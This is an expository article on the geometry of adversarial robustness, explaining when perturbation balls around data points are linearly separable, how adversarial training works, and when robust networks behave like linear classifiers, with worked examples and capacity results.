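# When perturbation balls are linearly separable, and when an adversarially trained network reduces to a linear classifier

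## What are perturbation balls, adversarial training and linear separability?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter its answer. The need for this became clear in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of the images wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, each in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

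That simple model was a linear classifier, which splits the input space with a single flat cut. Neural networks can cut along curved or jagged surfaces, and they need that freedom to resist an adversary on some kinds of data. On other kinds, a flat cut is as robust as any boundary can be, and an adversarially trained network may end up acting like a linear classifier.

### Linear classifiers and two-layer networks

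An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of d weights, w, and an offset b. It computes the score w·x + b, where w·x multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the results, and it predicts the sign of the score:

sign(w·x + b)

The prediction changes where the score is zero. Those inputs form a hyperplane, which is a single threshold when d = 1, a line when d = 2, and a plane when d = 3. A labelled dataset is linearly separable when some hyperplane has all the +1 points on one side and all the −1 points on the other.

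A two-layer network passes several such scores through a bent function φ and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x)

The network predicts the sign of f(x), and many versions add an offset to each unit and to the output. The usual choices of φ are the ReLU and the leaky ReLU. The ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0), replaces negative numbers with zero. The leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, multiplies them by α, so −2 becomes −1 when α = 0.5. Each unit puts a crease in f, which allows the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, to have corners.

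The creases can also cancel. For a leaky ReLU, φ(z) − φ(−z) equals (1 + α)z for every z, so two units with opposite input weights and opposite output weights add up to a linear function. A network with thousands of units can therefore be a linear classifier if its units pair up in this way. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) base a proof on such pairs in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*.

### Perturbation balls and robust accuracy

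Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. The list (3, −4) has ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. The perturbation ball of radius ε around a data point contains every input within distance ε of it. In two dimensions, an ℓ2 ball is a disc and an ℓ∞ ball is a square of side 2ε. For images, an adversary limited to an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε can change every pixel at once, each by at most ε.

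For a linear classifier with weight vector w, there is an exact formula for the most an adversary can shift the score. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. In general, an ℓp perturbation of size ε can shift the score by at most ε times the dual norm of w, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the largest shift is 0.7 under an ℓ∞ limit and 0.5 under an ℓ2 limit. Goodfellow and colleagues used the ℓ∞ formula to explain why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable to attack. With n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε.

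Standard accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it predicts the correct label at every point in the example's perturbation ball. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call this astuteness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

Standard and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data in which one feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with a fixed probability, say 95%. Each of d further features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of these d features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so a linear classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03y,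 which reduces robust accuracy to about 0.1%. A linear classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy, because the adversary cannot change the sign of a feature whose value is always +1 or −1. Ordinary training favours the classifier that uses the average, because the training objective does not account for the adversary.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

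Ordinary training picks the network's parameters θ so as to minimise the average loss, a number L that is large when the network is wrong or unsure. A common choice for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))). In adversarial training the loss at the worst point of each ball takes the place of the loss at the data point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in what became its standard form:

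minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximisation, where the adversary's attack finds a perturbation that raises the loss on each example in a batch, and the outer minimisation, where the trainer adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.

For a linear model with logistic loss and an ℓ∞ ball, the inner problem has a closed-form solution. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives its value as ln(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. No such formula exists for a network, so trainers rely on approximate attacks.

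The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, perturbs an input in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This step maximizes the loss over the ball if the loss is linear there, and it also does so for logistic regression.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point in the ball. It usually starts from a random point inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

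The gap between the last two figures shows that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples at points it did not try. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that gradient-based attacks rarely miss points with much higher loss. They acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

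### Separable points, disjoint balls, separable balls

Three properties of a dataset are easy to confuse: one hyperplane separates the points, the balls of opposite classes do not overlap, and one hyperplane separates the balls. One-dimensional data are enough to show that these properties differ.

Suppose three points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with labels +, − and +. Neighbouring points are a distance 1 apart, so their balls of radius ε are disjoint for any ε below 0.5. Yet no single threshold separates even the points, because a threshold lets the label change only once along the line and these labels change twice.

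| Points and labels | ε | Points separable by one threshold | Opposite-class balls disjoint | Balls separable by one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (−), 1 (+) | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| −1 (−), 1 (+) | 1.2 | yes | no | no |
| −1 (+), 0 (−), 1 (+) | 0.4 | no | yes | no |

A threshold can classify at most two of the three points correctly, for a robust accuracy of 67%. The rule "predict + when |x| is above 0.5" classifies all three balls correctly at ε = 0.4. A network with two ReLU units can implement this rule by computing |x| as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), adding an output offset of −0.5, and predicting + when the result is positive.

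On a line, if the points are separable and their balls are disjoint, a threshold halfway across the gap between the classes also separates the balls. In two dimensions, disjoint balls may not be linearly separable even when the points are. Suppose the + points are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the − point is at (0, 1), and ε = 0.6. The line at height 0.5 separates the points, and the balls don't overlap. But the two + balls reach up to (−2, 0.6) and (2, 0.6), so any line that keeps both balls on the + side also keeps the midpoint (0, 0.6) on that side, and this midpoint lies inside the − ball. The argument holds for both discs and squares. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a line that separates a set of points but crosses the squares around them.

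A dataset is robustly linearly separable when a single hyperplane has every perturbation ball entirely on the correct side. Feng and Paudice imagine adding every allowed perturbation of each point to the dataset, with the point's label unchanged, and ask whether the enlarged dataset is still linearly separable. The exact test compares ε with the widest margin any hyperplane can achieve.

The weaker condition of disjoint balls corresponds to what Yang and colleagues call r-separation, meaning that points of different classes lie at least 2r apart. They proved that for any r-separated data, some classifier is correct throughout every ball of radius r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearer class, and on the three-point example its output changes at −0.5 and 0.5, as with the rule above. They also found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart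 in ℓ∞ distance on a 0–1 pixel scale. Experimenters typically use ε = 0.031, so the balls are far from touching. Neither the proof nor the measurement shows whether the boundary between the classes can be flat.

### Three meanings of "reduces to a linear classifier"

Researchers who report that a robust network is really linear may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

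A network is *boundary-linear* if its decision boundary is a hyperplane, even if its output is not a linear function. An example is f(x) = φ(x₁) − φ(x₂) with leaky ReLUs, whose sign depends only on which of x₁ and x₂ is larger. With α = 0.5, the output is 1 at (2, 1) and −0.5 at (−2, −1), where a linear function without an offset would give −1. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, study larger trained networks whose units gather into two tight clusters and which are boundary-linear in the same way. They note that the result fails for the plain ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0). With this φ, the example's output is zero wherever x₁ and x₂ are both negative, so the boundary includes that whole region and is no longer a hyperplane.

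A network is *accuracy-equivalent to a linear model* if its robust accuracy is no better than that of the best linear classifier. This depends on the data, the norm and ε as much as on the network. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when the two classes are Gaussian with the same spherical covariance and the adversary has an ℓ2 limit, for any classifier, some linear classifier has a robust error rate at least as low. Every network is therefore accuracy-equivalent to a linear model in this setting, however nonlinear its decision boundary.

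A network is *locally linear* if its output or its loss is nearly a linear function inside each perturbation ball, even if it is not linear between the balls. For the three-point dataset with ε = 0.4, take a function that equals −1 between −0.4 and 0.4, equals +1 below −0.6 and above 0.6, and is linear in between. Four ReLU units with offsets can produce it. The function is constant, and therefore linear, in every ball. It has two decision thresholds, and its robust accuracy is 100%, compared with 67% for the best linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues had this ability in mind when they defended deep networks, as a linear model cannot be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs.

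None of the three properties implies both of the others. A boundary-linear network is always accuracy-equivalent to a linear model, since it makes the same predictions as one, but it need not be locally linear. For example, the function φ(x₁) − φ(x₂) has a crease through the ball around (2, 0), where raising x₂ by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5 but lowering x₂ by 0.5 raises it by only 0.25. Accuracy-equivalence implies neither of the other two. For the points −1 (−) and 1 (+) with ε = 0.5, a network that switches from − to + at 0 and back again at 5 has the same perfect robust accuracy as a threshold at 0. Its boundary is in two places, however, and its output can curve inside the balls. The four-unit function is locally linear without being boundary-linear or accuracy-equivalent. Local linearity is also a matter of degree. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of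 neural network decision boundaries* that adversarial training makes the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks flatter but not flat.

### Why the linear case matters

If a network is accuracy-equivalent to a linear model, its extra capacity adds no robustness. A linear classifier would do as well, and it takes less compute to train and is easier to inspect. Mądry and colleagues instead concluded from their experiments that robust classification needs much larger networks than ordinary classification, because the boundary has to bend around the balls. Their smallest networks learned accurate classifiers from clean images but predicted one fixed class when trained against PGD. Both positions can be right for different data and radii, and most of the theory is about when each one holds.

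The second reason is that linear models have exact guarantees. If the score of a correctly classified input is further from zero than ε times the dual norm of w, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction, which takes one line of arithmetic to check. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the multiclass version, which applies the same test to the gap between the highest score and each of the others. The full guarantee also applies to a boundary-linear network once someone has identified its hyperplane. Accuracy-equivalence certifies nothing about the network itself, but it does mean that a linear classifier with a certificate could replace the network without losing robust accuracy.

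Local linearity gives a weaker guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines γ(ε, x) as the largest gap, anywhere in the ball, between the true loss and the loss predicted from the gradient at x, ∇ℓ(x). A perturbation δ can then change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). This bound is a theorem, but the researchers had to estimate γ with 50 steps of PGD, which can miss the largest gap, so the bound computed for a real network may be too low.

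## When can one hyperplane separate every perturbation ball?

One hyperplane can separate every perturbation ball if and only if the dataset's ℓp margin is larger than ε. The ℓp margin is the largest possible distance, in the ℓp norm, between a separating hyperplane and the data point nearest to it. Equivalently, the convex hulls of the two classes must be more than 2ε apart. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. For example, the hull of three points in the plane is a triangle.

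### The margin condition

Take a data point x with label y, and a linear classifier with weights w and offset b. The classifier is correct throughout the ball if y(w·(x + δ) + b) is positive for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. Because the score is linear, the perturbation adds a single term to it:

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The last term is at least −ε‖w‖q, where ‖w‖q is the dual norm of w, because Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q‖δ‖p. The ℓ∞ attack described earlier reaches this bound. So does an ℓ2 attack that moves the point a distance ε straight towards the hyperplane, or straight away from it if the point is already on the wrong side. An ℓ1 attack reaches it by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by ε.

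Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) use the same step in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* to write the worst-case loss of a linear classifier in closed form for every convex, decreasing loss function.

The lowest value of the labelled score in the ball is therefore y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖q. A hyperplane separates all the balls if and only if this value is positive at every data point:

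y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖q

Dividing both sides by ‖w‖q gives a condition on the distance from x to the hyperplane. A perturbation that moves x onto the hyperplane must change the score by |w·x + b|, so by Hölder's inequality its ℓp length is at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖q. The attacks just described show that this length is enough. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) bases its method for finding separating planes on a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm.

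The condition is now that every data point lies on the correct side of the hyperplane, more than ε away in ℓp distance. If any hyperplane satisfies it, the one with the largest margin does too, so the balls are separable if and only if the ℓp margin exceeds ε. The inequality is strict because when ε equals the margin, some balls touch the hyperplane, where the score is zero.

In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) prove one half of this for the ℓ2 norm. If the data have margin γ and every perturbation has length at most α < γ, the maximum-margin hyperplane still separates the perturbed points with margin at least γ − α. They need this result because adversarial training keeps adding perturbed points to the data, and their analysis requires the growing dataset to stay separable.

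Whether to compare a published margin with ε or 2ε depends on how the paper defines the margin. *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming* (Mangasarian, 2003) defines it as the full distance between the parallel planes where the score is +1 and −1. This distance is 2/‖w‖q, and it should be compared with 2ε.

### The convex-hull condition

Every point in a convex hull is a weighted average of the data points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Let D be the shortest ℓp distance between a point in the hull of the + class and a point in the hull of the − class. The claim is that the ℓp margin equals D/2. The proof shows separately that the margin is at least D/2 and at most D/2.

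*No hyperplane has a margin above D/2.* Suppose a hyperplane separates the data with margin m. Its score is at least m‖w‖q at every + point and at most −m‖w‖q at every − point, and the same bounds hold for weighted averages within each class. For any P in the + hull and N in the − hull, subtracting the two scores gives w·(P − N) ≥ 2m‖w‖q. By Hölder's inequality, w·(P − N) ≤ ‖w‖q‖P − N‖p, so P and N are at least 2m apart. This includes the closest pair, which is D apart, so m ≤ D/2.

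*Some hyperplane reaches D/2.* Suppose D is positive. The set of all differences P − N is convex, and every member has an ℓp norm of at least D, so the set does not meet the open ball of radius D around the origin. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some nonzero w satisfies w·(P − N) ≥ w·u for every difference P − N and every u in that ball. Since w·u comes arbitrarily close to D‖w‖q on the ball, w·(P − N) ≥ D‖w‖q for every pair. If the offset b places the hyperplane halfway between the lowest-scoring + point and the highest-scoring − point, each class is at least D/2 from it.

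The Euclidean version is a standard result about support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained for a large margin. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, derive the usual training problem from the search for the closest points of the two hulls and note that the argument carries over to the 1-norm version. Bremner (2008), in *The duality between maximum separation and minimum distance*, proves the result for arbitrary norms. In the Euclidean case, the closest pair also gives the classifier directly. If v is the shortest vector from the − hull to the + hull, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) shows that the weights are 2v/‖v‖², scaled so that the closest points of the + and − classes score +1 and −1 respectively.

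The two conditions are dual to each other. Maximising over hyperplanes gives the same number as minimising over pairs of points. Any separating hyperplane gives a lower bound on the margin and any pair of hull points gives an upper bound, so a suitable hyperplane proves that the balls are separable, and a suitable pair proves that they are not.

The second kind of proof can be understood geometrically. Suppose P and N are at most 2ε apart, and let M be their midpoint. Then M = P + δ for some δ of length at most ε. Since P is a weighted average of + points, M is the same average of those points after each has moved by δ, and every moved point is still inside its own ball. A hyperplane that separates the balls must therefore have M on its + side. Applying the same reasoning to N puts M on the − side, so no such hyperplane exists. In the earlier example, with + points at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and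 a − point at (0, 1), D = 1 and the margin is 0.5, so no line can separate the balls at ε = 0.6.

Many theoretical papers leave out the offset b, so their hyperplanes must pass through the origin. Replacing each data point x by yx then reflects the − points through the origin, and the margin is the full distance from the origin to the hull of these points. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) derives the ℓ2 case. In this setting, Feng and Paudice use a dataset with two + points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/4. The hull is a vertical segment at ℓ∞ distance 1/2 from the origin, so the dataset is robustly linearly separable at any radius below 1/2, including theirs.

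### Balls far apart that no line can separate

The margin can be much smaller than the distance between the balls suggests. One example, in the ℓ2 norm, has − points at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and a + point at (0, 0.2).

The + point is √(10² + 0.2²) ≈ 10.002 from each − point, so balls of opposite classes stay disjoint until ε reaches about 5.001. But the convex hull of the − class is the segment from (−10, 0) to (10, 0), which passes 0.2 below the + point, so the margin is half of that, 0.1. For ε between 0.1 and 5, no line separates the balls even though they don't overlap.

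The horizontal line at height 0.1 has the largest margin. *An Iterative Geometric Approach to Optimizing Separating Hyperplanes* (2026) gives a way to confirm this without solving an optimisation problem. The test projects the data points closest to the candidate hyperplane onto it at right angles and forms the convex hull of each class's projections. The candidate has the largest margin if and only if these two hulls intersect. Here all three points are 0.1 from the line, so the test uses all of them. The − points project to −10 and 10 along the line, and the + point projects to 0, which lies between them, so the hulls intersect.

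As with the three points on a line, a single hyperplane can't separate the classes, but a rule with two thresholds can. If x₁ is the horizontal coordinate, the rule "predict + when |x₁| is below 5" classifies all three balls correctly for every ε below 5.

Changing the norm has almost no effect in this example. The hull distance is also 0.2 in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and the balls stay disjoint up to radius 5.1 in ℓ1 and 5 in ℓ∞. The height of the + point matters far more. Moving it up to (0, 20) raises the margin to 10, and half the distance to the nearest − point is then about 11.2, so the two limits nearly agree. They differ greatly when a point lies close to an average of the opposite class but far from every member of it.

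### How the norm changes the margin

In high dimensions, whether one hyperplane can separate every perturbation ball can depend on the choice of norm. For example, if the only + point is (1, …, 1)/√d and the only − point is −(1, …, 1)/√d, each hull is a single point, and the difference between them has d entries, each equal to 2/√d. The last column of the table uses d = 3072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

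| Norm of the adversary | Distance between the points | Margin | Margin at d = 3072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2√d | √d | 55.4 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 2/√d | 1/√d | 0.018 |

The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255 ≈ 0.031, is larger than 0.018, so an ℓ2 margin of 1 does not protect against this adversary. Adding 0.5 to every coordinate turns the two points into uniform grey images with brightness 0.518 and 0.482, and the adversary can change both into the same mid-grey. A perturbation of 8/255 in every coordinate has ℓ2 length (8/255) × 55.4 ≈ 1.74, well over the margin of 1.

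This pair is the worst case, because the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is always between its ℓ2 norm divided by √d and its ℓ2 norm. These bounds apply to the differences between hull points, so the ℓ∞ margin of any separable dataset is between its ℓ2 margin divided by √d and its ℓ2 margin. The two margins can also be equal, as they are for the points (1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 0, …, 0), where both are 1. The ℓ∞ margin is close to the ℓ2 margin if the classes differ strongly in a few coordinates, and far below it if they differ slightly in all of them.

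The best hyperplane also depends on the norm. Suppose the − point is at (0, 0) and the + point is at (2, 1). The line with the largest ℓ2 margin is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5, with a margin of about 1.12. Both points have a labelled score of 2.5 and the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 3, so the line's ℓ∞ distance from each point is about 0.83. The vertical line x₁ = 1 has an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from each point. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9, the first line therefore cuts through both ℓ∞ balls, while the vertical line separates them. A standard support vector machine can thus fail on some ℓ∞ balls even when another hyperplane separates them all.

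### Testing a dataset

The margin of a separable dataset is the solution to a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the hyperplane where it was, so one can fix the scale by requiring every labelled score to be at least 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖q for the smallest w that meets the requirement:

minimise ‖w‖q subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 at every data point

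One run gives the answer for every radius, because the balls are separable for each ε below 1/‖w‖q and for no other.

For an ℓ2 adversary, q is 2, and minimising ‖w‖2² gives a quadratic program, the classical hard-margin support vector machine. For an ℓ∞ adversary, q is 1, and the problem is a linear program. Its standard form expresses each weight as the difference of two non-negative variables and minimises the sum of all these variables. Mangasarian describes both programs and the dual norms behind them. An ℓ1 adversary also gives a linear program, which minimises the largest absolute weight.

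For the three points in the plane, the constraints can be solved by hand. The two − points require b ≤ −1 − 10|w₁|, and the + point requires 0.2w₂ + b ≥ 1. Together these give w₂ ≥ 10 + 50|w₁|. The smallest solution is w = (0, 10) with b = −1, and its margin is 1/10, which matches the hull calculation. A larger two-class problem, with 10,000 images of 3,072 values each, gives a linear program with 6,145 variables and 10,000 main constraints.

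If no hyperplane separates the unperturbed points, no w satisfies the constraints. Some software does not report this. Gupta and Kalantari (2016) note in *A Comparison of the Triangle Algorithm and SMO* that sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), then the leading method for training support vector machines, does not determine whether the data are separable. They compare it with the Triangle Algorithm, which tests whether the two hulls are disjoint. Solving a linear program with the same constraints and nothing to minimise also shows whether any w satisfies them.

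One can check the output without trusting the solver. Substituting the returned w and b into the margin condition gives a lower bound on the margin. The solver's dual solution gives weights for a pair of hull points, and half the distance between them is an upper bound. If ε is below the lower bound or at least as large as the upper bound, the answer is certain despite rounding errors.

Measuring *how far* a dataset is from being separable is much harder. Bremner extends the margin to overlapping hulls by giving it a negative value, whose size is the smallest shift of one hull that would make the two separable. Computing this value is NP-hard in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem is harder for overlapping hulls because the weight vector must have a dual norm of exactly 1, and the surface of a ball is not convex. For separable hulls, the dual norm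 can be anything up to 1, which gives a convex set.

### What a negative answer proves

If the margin is ε or less, we can conclude only that every linear classifier misclassifies some point in at least one ball.

Even when no hyperplane separates the balls, a nonlinear classifier may not do better. With the two grey images at ε = 8/255, the balls overlap, so no classifier can be right on both. Telling these cases apart also requires finding the closest pair of points with different labels. If they are more than 2ε apart, a nonlinear classifier can separate the balls even though no hyperplane can.

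*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) constructs image data on which the difference is large. Each image is square, has d pixels and contains one line, which is vertical in the + class and horizontal in the − class. Line pixels have the value 1 and the rest 0. A small amount a is then added to every pixel of a + image and subtracted from every pixel of a − image. A linear classifier can separate the classes by total brightness, but it can't use the direction of the line.

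Averaging all the vertical-line images gives a uniform image with the value 1/√d + a at every pixel, and averaging all the horizontal-line images gives one with the value 1/√d − a. Neither average contains the line, and the two differ only by 2a per pixel, an ℓ2 distance of 2a√d. By the hull condition, no linear classifier can therefore have an ℓ2 margin above a√d, which Fawzi and colleagues' brightness classifier reaches. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the margin is only a.

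They illustrate the case d = 4 with a = 0.05, where the linear ℓ2 margin is 0.1. Each vertical-line image is about 1.43 from each horizontal-line image, so the balls stay disjoint up to a radius of about 0.71, seven times the linear margin. In their experiment, a quadratic classifier also labelled every image correctly. Changing its output took a perturbation that visibly altered the direction of the line, whereas a barely perceptible perturbation changed the linear classifier's output.

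Even when no hyperplane separates every ball, a linear classifier can still get most of the balls right. For example, one mislabelled image inside the hull of the opposite class reduces the hull distance to zero, even if a hyperplane separates all the other balls with margin left over. When a hyperplane does separate every ball in the dataset, new examples from the same source may still fall closer to it or on the wrong side.

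### Allowing some violations

When no hyperplane separates all the balls, one can look for a hyperplane that separates most of them, but an exact search can take a great deal of computation. Mangasarian studied a related problem in 1997, finding the plane that minimises the total distance of misclassified points from it. With ℓ1 distances, this problem can be solved with 2n linear programs, where n is the number of coordinates. For every other ℓp norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a decision version of the problem is NP-complete.

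Practical methods replace the count of errors with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), where t is the labelled score. With the worst perturbation in each ball, the total loss is the sum over all data points of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖q)

This is a convex function of w and b, and for an ℓ∞ adversary minimising it is again a linear program. Its minimum is zero if and only if the dataset is robustly linearly separable, because if a hyperplane satisfies the margin condition, scaling up w and b brings every term to zero. A positive minimum limits how many balls the classifier can get wrong, since each ball with any misclassified point adds at least 1 to the sum. For example, a total of 30 on 1,000 points guarantees that at least 970 balls are classified entirely correctly. For the three points in the plane at ε = 1, the minimum is 2, and the solution predicts − everywhere, which is correct for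 two of the three balls.

Mangasarian's 2003 paper gives a small example of unperturbed points, with + at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and − at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The convex hulls of the two classes cross at (0.5, 0.5), so the points are not linearly separable. Minimising the hinge loss can give the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, which misclassifies only (1, 1). The other three points are 0.35 from this line in ℓ2 distance and 0.25 in ℓ∞ distance. This classifier therefore has 75% robust accuracy up to those radii, although no hyperplane separates all the perturbation balls at any ε.

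The hull picture also has a version for inseparable data. Bennett and Bredensteiner limit the weight of any single point in an average, which shrinks each hull away from its outliers. They prove that finding the closest points of these reduced hulls is equivalent to training the standard support vector machine for inseparable data with matching parameters.

That standard machine minimises λ‖w‖ plus the hinge losses of the unperturbed points, with λ a positive constant. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that the penalty λ‖w‖ has an exact interpretation as robustness to an adversary whose perturbations, summed over the whole dataset, have total length at most λ in the norm dual to the one in the penalty. But adversarial training lets the adversary move every point by ε at the same time. Xu and colleagues call such independent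 limits box-type uncertainty and consider them too conservative for noisy data, where disturbances rarely all take their worst values together.

Their theorem assumes that the data are not linearly separable. The proof needs this because every hyperplane then misclassifies some point, where the hinge loss is already positive. An adversary that uses its whole budget on this point raises the total loss by λ‖w‖, and splitting the budget across points cannot raise it by more. On separable data, the worst-case loss can differ from the penalised objective. For example, take a + point at 5 and a − point at −5 on a line, with w = 1, b = 0 and λ = 1. The penalised objective is 1, but the worst-case loss is 0, because no perturbation of total length 1 brings either labelled score below 4. The support vector machine's penalty matches the per-point adversary only in special cases, such as when every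 labelled score is below 1 and λ equals ε times the number of points.

### More than two classes

A linear classifier for several classes has a weight vector and an offset for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. It is correct throughout the ball around x if the true class y beats every other class k by enough:

(w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k > ε‖w_y − w_k‖q

The two-class proof also works here when applied to the difference between two classes' scores. For a fixed ε, finding suitable weights is still a convex problem, and it is a linear program if the adversary has an ℓ∞ limit. Unlike in the two-class case, solving the problem once does not give the answer for all radii, because each pair of classes has its own norm term. We can find the largest separable radius by bisection on ε.

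Checking the hull distance for each pair of classes is a useful shortcut, because a single pair at 2ε or less rules out every linear classifier. But a linear classifier may not exist even if every pair is more than 2ε apart. The differences w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₃ must add up to w₁ − w₃, so hyperplanes that separate the classes two at a time may not combine into one classifier.

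## How large can the balls be when the data are random and high-dimensional?

For random data, the maximum ball size depends mainly on the number of data points per dimension. A hyperplane that separates all the perturbation balls almost certainly exists if this ratio is below a critical value, called the capacity, and almost certainly doesn't if it is above. The capacity falls as the balls grow.

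### Points without balls

Take n points in d dimensions and label each one + or − by tossing a fair coin. Cover worked out the probability that a hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, gives his formula, which simplifies to

Pr(separable) = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2^(n−1)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The positions of the points don't matter, provided that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

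The right-hand side is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses. If n is d or less, this is certain, so a hyperplane can produce every labelling. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and the probability is exactly one half by symmetry. The number of heads varies by only about √n around its mean, so the transition sharpens as d grows. In 10 dimensions, 19 points are separable with probability 59% and 21 points with probability 41%. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability is about 99% for 1,900 points and 1.5% for 2,100. The capacity for points is therefore 2 per dimension. An offset b acts like one extra dimension, which makes no difference in the limit of large d.

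Two classes of CIFAR-10 together have 10,000 training images of 3,072 values each, or about 3.3 points per dimension. If these images were relabelled by coin toss, a hyperplane would have practically no chance of separating them. So if a hyperplane does separate the true classes, there must be a real relation between pixels and labels.

### Balls around Gaussian points

Gardner calculated the capacity when the hyperplane must also stay at least a distance κ from every point. Her calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, that the labels are random, and that n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. Chung writes the result as an integral, which works out to

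α(κ) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Here Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ, and φ(κ) is its density at κ.

| Required ℓ2 margin κ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per dimension, α(κ) | 2 | 1.71 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At κ = 0, Φ is 1/2 and the last term is zero, which gives Cover's value of 2. At κ = 1, the denominator is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 ≈ 1.92, so the capacity is about 0.52.

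If the hyperplane had a random direction, the labelled distances of the points from it would follow a standard normal distribution, and some would fall short of κ. The denominator is the average squared shortfall, counting zero for points whose labelled distance is at least κ. The transition comes where the squared shortfalls, added up over all n points, equal d.

This formula also applies to perturbation balls. A full-dimensional ℓ2 ball of radius ε extends a distance ε in every direction, including towards the hyperplane, so by the margin condition, separating such balls around standard Gaussian points is the same problem as separating the points with margin κ = ε. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015) draw the same equivalence for full-dimensional balls in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*.

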